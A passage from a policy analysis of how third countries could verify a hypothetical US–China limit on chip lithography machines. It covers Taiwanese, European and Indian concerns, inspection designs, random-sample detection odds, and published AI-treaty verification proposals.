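Some people in Taiwan also believe in a "silicon shield": the world's dependence on the island's fabs protects it, because an attack would hurt China and give other countries a reason to help. A limit that shrank TSMC's output, or encouraged it to build more in Arizona, would weaken the shield even if both powers obeyed it. Sceptics reply that Beijing would decide on war for political reasons and has long known the harm war would do to China. The shield has never been tested, but a Taiwanese official who believes in it would oppose the agreement however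 good the inspections were.

Taipei would probably worry most about what Washington had given up to get the agreement. Before the September summit, American allies in Asia feared that Trump might soften his support for Taiwan in exchange for an economic success, according to AsiaOne's *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Browne reports that in May Trump had told reporters he would bring up arms sales to Taiwan in his talks with Xi, though another of the six assurances was that the United States would not consult China before selling arms to Taiwan.

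Taiwan would need to know whether the United States had privately promised China to delay an arms shipment. Inspectors in a fab could not discover such a promise, so Taiwan would have to look for signs of it in American budgets, delivery dates and votes in Congress. Smooth inspections might even give Taiwan reason to worry, because a president who valued the agreement might not want to endanger it by selling Taiwan weapons.

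### Europe and countries without a chip industry

The rest of Europe shares some of the Dutch and Japanese worries. According to The Economist, many European governments fear that Washington is damaging their interests while seeking its own preferential deals with China. Before Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in November, allies worried that he would take positions on Ukraine without consulting them (Ravid 2026, *U.S. allies on edge as Trump heads to summit*). The European Union has common export rules, but its member governments issue the licences. Brussels could therefore coordinate a response to a Chinese breach, but would need The Hague and Berlin to carry it out.

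Germany matters because Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers. Precision optics were reportedly the main obstacle for the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen, so the German government would want to know whether inspectors had found German components in a Chinese machine. Inspectors count only complete machines under the agreement, so they could correctly report that a hall contained none even if it held a crate of Zeiss mirrors.

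India has only begun to acquire the machines. In May 2026 ASML signed a memorandum with Tata Electronics to equip a new fab in Gujarat, Verdict reports. The fab will make older kinds of chips, but Indian officials would want to know whether the US and China planned to stop latecomers from making more advanced ones. India refused to join the NPT because it objected to the privileges of the five nuclear powers, and it could object to a lithography agreement on similar grounds.

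Most countries will never own an advanced lithography machine, but they will buy chips and AI services, which a limit might make more expensive. Browne notes that countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines lack the trade weapons and political weight to resist a deal between the two powers. Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador to Malaysia, said before the May summit that it might look as if Beijing and Washington were making all the region's important decisions.

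A government that distrusts both the United States and China could still find a joint report useful. It might expect each to lie about its own machines, but the other would have a reason to contradict the lie. If both signed the same statement, either it was true or they had agreed to deceive everyone else. A government in Jakarta that believed in a G2 would take the second possibility seriously, and the statement alone could not rule it out.

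### Trust in Washington and trust in its inspectors

Browne writes that trust in Washington is falling across the region, though he gives no figures. Pollsters have had no lithography agreement to ask about, and general distrust of the United States could make people either more or less supportive of one.

Someone who doubts that Trump would defend Taiwan might readily believe American inspectors who accused China of hiding machines, since the accusation would suit Washington, but distrust a report that found no violations if it came out a week before a summit. Public opinion would matter mostly indirectly. Officials would judge the evidence, but a government that wanted to cut off spare parts or admit foreign inspectors would have to persuade voters.

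## What outside checks could add, and why the two powers might accept them

The simplest outside check, a register of the machines that ASML and its competitors have delivered, needs no permission from either power. More revealing checks require the two powers to let inspectors who work for neither government into their fabs, and to give up the option of settling a breach in private.

### Five ways to check from outside

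| Design | What the outsider sees | What it can miss | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body that reaches independent conclusions | Machines at every declared site, and both sides' inspection reports | Undeclared sites, unless it may visit them | Fab layouts and capacity, to international staff |
| Observers at bilateral inspections | The American or Chinese team at work | Sites the team skips; deals in the joint commission | Fab layouts and capacity, to the observer's government |
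| Re-inspection of a random sample | Machines at the sites it draws | A few false entries; undeclared sites | Layouts and capacity at fewer fabs |
| Manufacturers' records | Deliveries, service visits and orders for parts | Machines built in China; old machines that others service | Customers' repair and production data |
| A right for third countries to raise a challenge | An answer, or a visit to one place | Anything nobody suspects | The site in question, and perhaps the challenger's source |

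An outside body modeled on the IAEA's role in Argentina and Brazil would count the machines itself and publish its own conclusion. A staff of ten could probably do this, even with travel and paperwork, since two inspectors spending two days at each of 100 declared sites would use 400 working days a year. The main reason to settle for a weaker check would be that the two powers refused to admit so many outsiders.

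Outside observers would be easier to add. A South Korean official accompanying American inspectors in Wuxi would also see an empty bay, so Washington could not certify the site without Seoul knowing about it. But the Americans would still choose which fabs to visit, and if Washington wanted to avoid a dispute, it could skip the ones it was worried about. The observer's government might also keep quiet, especially if it was waiting for an American export licence. Rotating the observer role among several countries would make such silence less likely.

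### What ASML and its competitors can see

ASML says it knows where all its EUV machines are. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and unnamed people quoted by Taipei Times (2024) said ASML could use this access to shut one down remotely. ASML declined to comment. Its *Customer support* page also advertises software that monitors machines' performance and can spot lost productivity in a customer's fab.

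None of this shows that ASML can see a machine's location or output from the Netherlands without the customer's help. Chip companies guard their production data closely, and a company that wanted to hide a machine could disconnect it from the network. But it would then have to run the machine without ASML's updates and engineers, which would be very hard with EUV. An outside body could therefore treat a lost connection as a reason to ask questions, though not as proof of a breach.

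Much less is public about DUV machines. The remote shut-off reportedly covers only EUV, and there seems to be no comparable public account of what Nikon or Canon can see. Some DUV machines are decades old, dealers resell them, and a fab's own engineers or an independent company may maintain them. As far as anyone has shown, all foreign machines in China are DUV, so delivery and service records would be more useful there than remote monitoring.

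An outside body could compare those records with China's declaration:

machines that should be in China = deliveries − machines scrapped or shipped out

Suppose ASML and Nikon have delivered 320 immersion machines to China and can document that ten were scrapped or left the country. China should then have 310. If it declares 295, the outside body can ask about the 15 serial numbers missing from the declaration. The body could also check orders for parts, and ask a fab that lists ten machines why it buys enough replacement parts for 13.

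The manufacturers are not neutral. ASML, for example, would lose a lot of business if its records exposed a Chinese breach, so an outside body would need to compare the manufacturers' records with customs data and the customers' accounts. Sharing service data could also get ASML into trouble under China's decrees on foreign sanctions.

Delivery records are safer because ASML keeps them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government also licenses exports of immersion machines, so it should already have many of the machines' addresses. Japan should have similar information about Nikon's machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments could combine their lists without asking Washington or Beijing.

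### Re-checking a random sample

A body that could not visit every declared site could still learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose there are N declared sites, d of them have false entries, and the body re-checks n. The chance that it finds at least one false entry is:

chance of discovery = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of those choices that include no site with a false entry. So the fraction is the chance that the inspectors' sample misses every false entry.

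Take 100 sites, five with false entries, and 20 re-checks. The first false entry escapes if it is among the 80 sites that the inspectors leave out, which has a probability of 80/100. The second then has to be among the other 79 of the remaining 99, and so on:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 0.32

The inspectors therefore have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise it to 95 per cent they would have to re-check 45 sites. The number of false entries matters as much as the number of visits:

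| Sites re-checked, out of 100 | One false entry | Five false entries | Ten false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |

These figures depend on the outside body drawing the sample itself. If Beijing or Washington could influence the draw, or learned the result a week early, it could steer inspectors away from a problem or move machines to replace missing ones. The agreement could forbid moving any machine once the body announces its sample. US–Russian missile treaties had a similar rule for bases awaiting inspection.

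The figures also hold only if the inspectors recognise every false entry they come across. A fab might fit a false serial plate, or present a stripped shell as a machine under repair. If the inspectors recognised only four out of five false entries, their chance of finding at least one would drop from 68 to 59 per cent. Manufacturers' records would help, because an ASML engineer could use them to say which parts a machine with a given serial number should contain.

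Outside re-checks can make a clean report much more reliable. In the earlier example, where Washington conceals half of the breaches it detects, 92 of 100 hypothetical cases produce clean reports, and 12 of those reports are wrong. Suppose every breach consists of five false entries among 100 sites, and the outside body re-checks 20 sites and publishes what it finds. On average, it would expose 68 per cent of the 12 wrong reports, leaving 3.8 among 83.8 clean ones. The chance that a clean report hides a breach would fall from 13 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

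Re-checking would help even if Washington concealed everything. A clean report would then be worthless by itself, leaving a 20 per cent chance of a breach, but re-checking a sample would lower that to 7.4 per cent. The sample would help less if each breach involved one false entry instead of five, lowering the 13 per cent only to 11. A single false entry could hide three EUV machines, so it would make sense to count every site that has EUV and keep the random draw for the others.

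### Fabs that are not on the list

Outside inspectors could re-check all 100 declared sites and still learn nothing about a fab that China had left off the list. Suppose half of the 12 breaches behind clean reports are undeclared fabs, and the other half are false entries of the kind described above. Re-checking 20 sites would then lower the chance of a breach only from 13 per cent to 9 per cent. If all 12 were undeclared fabs, the chance would stay at 13 per cent.

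Finding a secret chip factory requires a lead and the right to follow it up. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list several sources of leads that a country can use without the suspect's cooperation, including satellites, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They focus mostly on hidden data centres but apply some of the same methods to chip factories. They also describe how a government could defeat each one, by building underground, paying through shell companies, making its own chips instead of importing them, and letting few people know about the project.

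A small hidden fab might be hard to detect from its photoresist purchases or power use. If it processed 20,000 wafers a month and coated each one 40 times, using two millilitres of photoresist per coat, it would need about 1,600 litres a month. A large declared fab could order that much extra and pass it on. An EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt of power, so three or four would hardly stand out in an industrial district, although the rest of the fab would need much more.

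Insiders may be the best source of information. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the misuse of customer funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer in Shenzhen who came forward would risk far more than a career, and a reward would be of little use unless the whole family could leave the country.

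A lead can also come from combining pieces of information that mean little on their own. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) explains that the IAEA compares what a state declares with its own inspection results and with outside information, including what governments volunteer about one another. Its software collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, updating the collection twice a day, and analysts then check the entries by hand. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public version for AI fairly soon, because it would need no government's consent. A version for lithography could follow job advertisements for optics engineers, patents, and purchases of cleanroom equipment.

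Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. That works while only a few known companies make the chips. The same approach suits ASML's machines, but a Chinese machine would be built inside the country that wanted to hide it. Outsiders would have to look for the German mirrors or Japanese chemicals that went into it, which would stop working once China could make those too.

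The outside body would need the right to visit sites that neither power had declared, because even a very good lead would remain only a suspicion if nobody could enter the building.

### A right to raise a challenge

Third countries could use a right to request explanations or inspections without running an inspectorate themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask another to explain something suspicious and should get an answer within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection by the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accuser may send an observer if the inspected country agrees.

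In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea for a draft AI treaty but reverse the voting rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work towards AI that could outthink humanity. Under their draft, any member may request a challenge inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. But the inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so China could block a Japanese request to inspect a building in Shenzhen.

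A voting rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would suit third countries much better. But that treaty's members have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections, so countries would probably make more use of the right to ask written questions. If Dutch records showed 15 missing machines, the Dutch government could ask China where they were without accusing it of anything, and inspectors could then check the claims in China's answer.

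### Who would receive the findings

Most published schemes for verifying AI agreements explain in detail how inspectors would detect cheating, but they offer much less to governments outside the deal.

The MIRI draft comes closest to the agreement in this example. Its rules on chip-making equipment explicitly cover lithography. A joint technical body would coordinate inspections, while the United States and China would each run separate verification through their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. The council could invite other members of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive information. It would also appoint the head of the technical body, and could dismiss that person and veto the body's decisions.

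This arrangement makes sense for Washington and Beijing because neither has to trust the technical body or the other's spies. But an official in The Hague would see a body whose money, director and rules all came from the two countries it was checking. The draft also requires the council's unanimous approval for every transfer of chip-making equipment, even between members, so China could block a sale of EUV machines from ASML to TSMC. Scher and colleagues do allow for a larger council, and suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under an arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA.

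*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) offers third countries even less. Under its proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, work logs and code. To make sure that no large project stayed hidden, the two governments would also get production and sales records from the main chip suppliers and compare them with the computing power that each side declared. Many of those suppliers are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have no part in judging the evidence their companies provided.

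| Proposal | Who checks | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A joint technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts | Washington and Beijing in full; others if the council chooses |
| Choussat and Khoja | American and Chinese inspectors | The two governments |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors from the other country or an international team | Mainly the other party to the deal |
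| Harack and colleagues | Left open | The country under inspection and the one checking it |
| Belfield | An international agency | Every country that trades in advanced chips, through a certificate |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately takes no position on whether an international institution should run the checks, but it notes that institutions are most useful when three or more states have to cooperate. It also proposes a data centre in a neutral country where two rivals could test each other's claims about AI systems without handing over the data.

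A cryptographic hash could make inspection reports under a lithography agreement harder to alter unnoticed. It is a short code that anyone with the document can compute. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but it changes if someone alters a single word. Inspectors could send an outside body the hash of each report before leaving the fab. If a dispute arose later, the outside body could check whether the report presented was the original. This would stop officials from quietly changing a finding during trade talks, but inspectors could still write a false report.

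*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offers other countries the most. Belfield describes an international agency that checks how each country regulates advanced AI, and a separate agreement under which only countries approved by the agency could import the best chips. A registry would identify every chip, and auditors would check a random selection. The agency's certificate would contain little detail, but a government such as Indonesia's would at least know whether the agency had approved China.

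Krawec considers inventories of AI hardware a poor prospect for now because no central authority exists that could demand them. The US–China agreement would partly avoid that problem, since both sides would already be compiling complete lists of machines for each other. They would only have to send a copy to someone else.

### What the two powers already accept

Both countries already let outside inspectors in, though mostly on their own terms. The NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary offer listing civil plants that the IAEA may inspect. The American agreement took effect in 1980 and the Chinese one in 1989. The United States leaves out anything of direct importance to national security and can take a plant off its list. The IAEA usually inspects only a few of the listed plants, since it has little reason to spend money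 checking for weapons production in a country that already has nuclear weapons.

The voluntary offers provide weak verification. The IAEA reports each year on the nuclear material at the plants it selected and draws no conclusion about the rest of the country. If Washington and Beijing copied this for lithography, they could show outsiders a few model fabs and keep them out of the fabs of most interest.

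The reason for the American offer is more encouraging. When President Johnson announced the offer in December 1967, West Germany, Japan and others were objecting that the NPT would spare American industry from inspection. The United States wanted them to sign and was willing to accept some inspections to persuade them.

Chemical plant inspections are a stronger precedent. The United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and both must admit OPCW inspectors to commercial plants. But Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection if it might threaten national security. An agreement on lithography would probably need a similar escape clause to get through Congress. Third countries could ask that any refusal be made public, so that they would at least know which fab had not been inspected.

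### What supplier countries could demand

Buyers have often accepted inspection because suppliers required it. Euratom's founders wrote safeguards into their treaty mainly to import American nuclear material, according to Mildenstein in the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. The United States insisted that the material remain traceable and in civilian use.

Lithography suppliers control their market more tightly than nuclear suppliers ever did. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Netherlands could require a fab to admit outside inspectors before ASML sold it another machine or serviced the ones it had. The US State Department already runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern, which Wasil and colleagues describe.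 Officials check the buyer before granting a licence and may visit after delivery to see where the goods went.

Washington has used this kind of pressure on Beijing with some success. American trade officials need Chinese consent to check on exports inside China, and by 2022 many of their visits had stalled. That October the US Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on a list of unverified companies. After another 60 days, the buyer could lose access to American technology. By December Beijing had allowed enough checks for the department to take about two dozen Chinese organisations off the list.

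The Dutch and Japanese governments would have more trouble imposing such a condition on both powers at once. China needs ASML's engineers to keep its immersion machines running, but it would respond to a new condition by spending even more on its own industry, and it could restrict rare earths. The United States needs ASML too, for the EUV machines at Intel and at TSMC's Arizona plant. But ASML makes light sources in California, and the MATCH Act, if it passed, would extend American rules to Dutch exports. The Hague and Tokyo would also have to act together, because customers would switch to Nikon if the condition bound only ASML.

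Other countries would have their best chance of getting outside checks if the two powers wanted something from them. To stop chip production from moving abroad, the powers would need South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to accept limits of their own. Seoul could agree on condition that an outside body also counted the machines in Shanghai and Arizona. West Germany and Japan were in much the same position in 1967. This bargain would probably work better than threatening to withhold spare parts, because the two powers could not get around it by building their own machines.

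### What the powers could gain from an outside check

Washington and Beijing also have their own reasons to want outside checks. The United States relies on allies to make its export controls work, and it would be much easier to persuade the Dutch government with an accusation that an outside body had confirmed than with another American briefing. A neutral inspector with a right to visit could have settled the 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China within a week or two.

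China would gain protection from false accusations. If a missing machine turned up in a repair shop, the Dutch would more readily believe that from outside inspectors than from Beijing.

These benefits apply only to a country that expects to comply. A government planning to cheat would see an outside body as an added risk, and one unsure of its future plans might prefer to avoid limiting its options. Washington and Beijing would each notice if the other objected too strongly, so both have some reason to temper their objections.

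### What they would give up

The first objection will be that inspections could expose secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a basic trade-off in verification, in which the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less secure. A visitor to a leading-edge fab might learn how many wafers it processes, which suppliers it uses and how it arranges its tools. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections at AI companies would change little, because rival states can already steal most of what they want from those companies. Their argument is less convincing for lithography, since years of industrial espionage have not given China a working EUV industry.

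An outside check would add much less to the risk of leaking technology secrets than the bilateral inspections would. Once Washington had let Chinese inspectors stand next to an EUV machine in Arizona, a Swiss or Brazilian inspector could tell Beijing little more. Outside inspectors could also leave their phones at the door and work with screens hiding sensitive parts, as inspectors do at Brazil's Resende uranium enrichment plant. The greater danger is probably that an inspector would later join a competing chipmaker, but a contract could forbid that for a few years.

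Cost should not be a serious obstacle. ABACC's budget is about $5 million a year. Twice that would be less than a twentieth of the price of one EUV machine, which Taipei Times puts at over €200 million. Each inspection might interrupt production for a few hours, but the fab would already be stopping for the American or Chinese team.

Both governments would find the loss of control harder to accept. They could not settle a breach privately in the joint commission if an independent inspector had seen the same empty bay and was going to publish the finding. Third countries want an outside check because it would prevent such private settlements, so a compromise that let the two powers approve each finding before publication would remove most of the check's value.

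A delay before disclosure might be easier to accept. The outside body could give the joint commission 60 days to correct a mistake, then tell third countries what it had found, whether or not the two sides had fixed it. An honest clerical error would cause no scandal, and a government could use the time to negotiate but could not keep a breach secret permanently.

### Who would do the counting

Both powers would want a say over the inspectors, as countries have under IAEA agreements. The MIRI draft requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the team for a challenge inspection. If China could reject individual inspectors after learning where they were going, it could delay a visit until the building was empty. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by having members object to inspectors in advance, within 30 days of receiving the list of names. Once the OPCW has announced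 an inspection, the host cannot remove anyone from the team.

The harder problem is finding people for the list. Few engineers can tell a complete immersion machine from a convincing shell, and most of them work for ASML, Nikon or a chipmaker that buys from them. The IAEA knows how to run inspections and handle secrets, but it has no expertise in lithography, and its member states would have to give it a new mandate. Imec, a chip research centre in Belgium, has the machines and the engineers, but it works closely with ASML, and Beijing would object that Belgium belongs to NATO.

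In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States would be unlikely to accept inspectors from that organisation, and Trump's dislike of international regulators would make almost any new organisation difficult to set up while he is president.

Third countries could begin training inspectors before either power agreed to admit them. Retired engineers from several countries could practise on machines in South Korea or Taiwan, checking serial numbers against ASML's records and trying to spot false entries planted by the hosts. Samsung and TSMC would probably object to each other's former engineers walking through their fabs. The organisers would have to work out what visitors may see and who may send them, which would be easier during practice in Hsinchu than during a real inspection in Shanghai.
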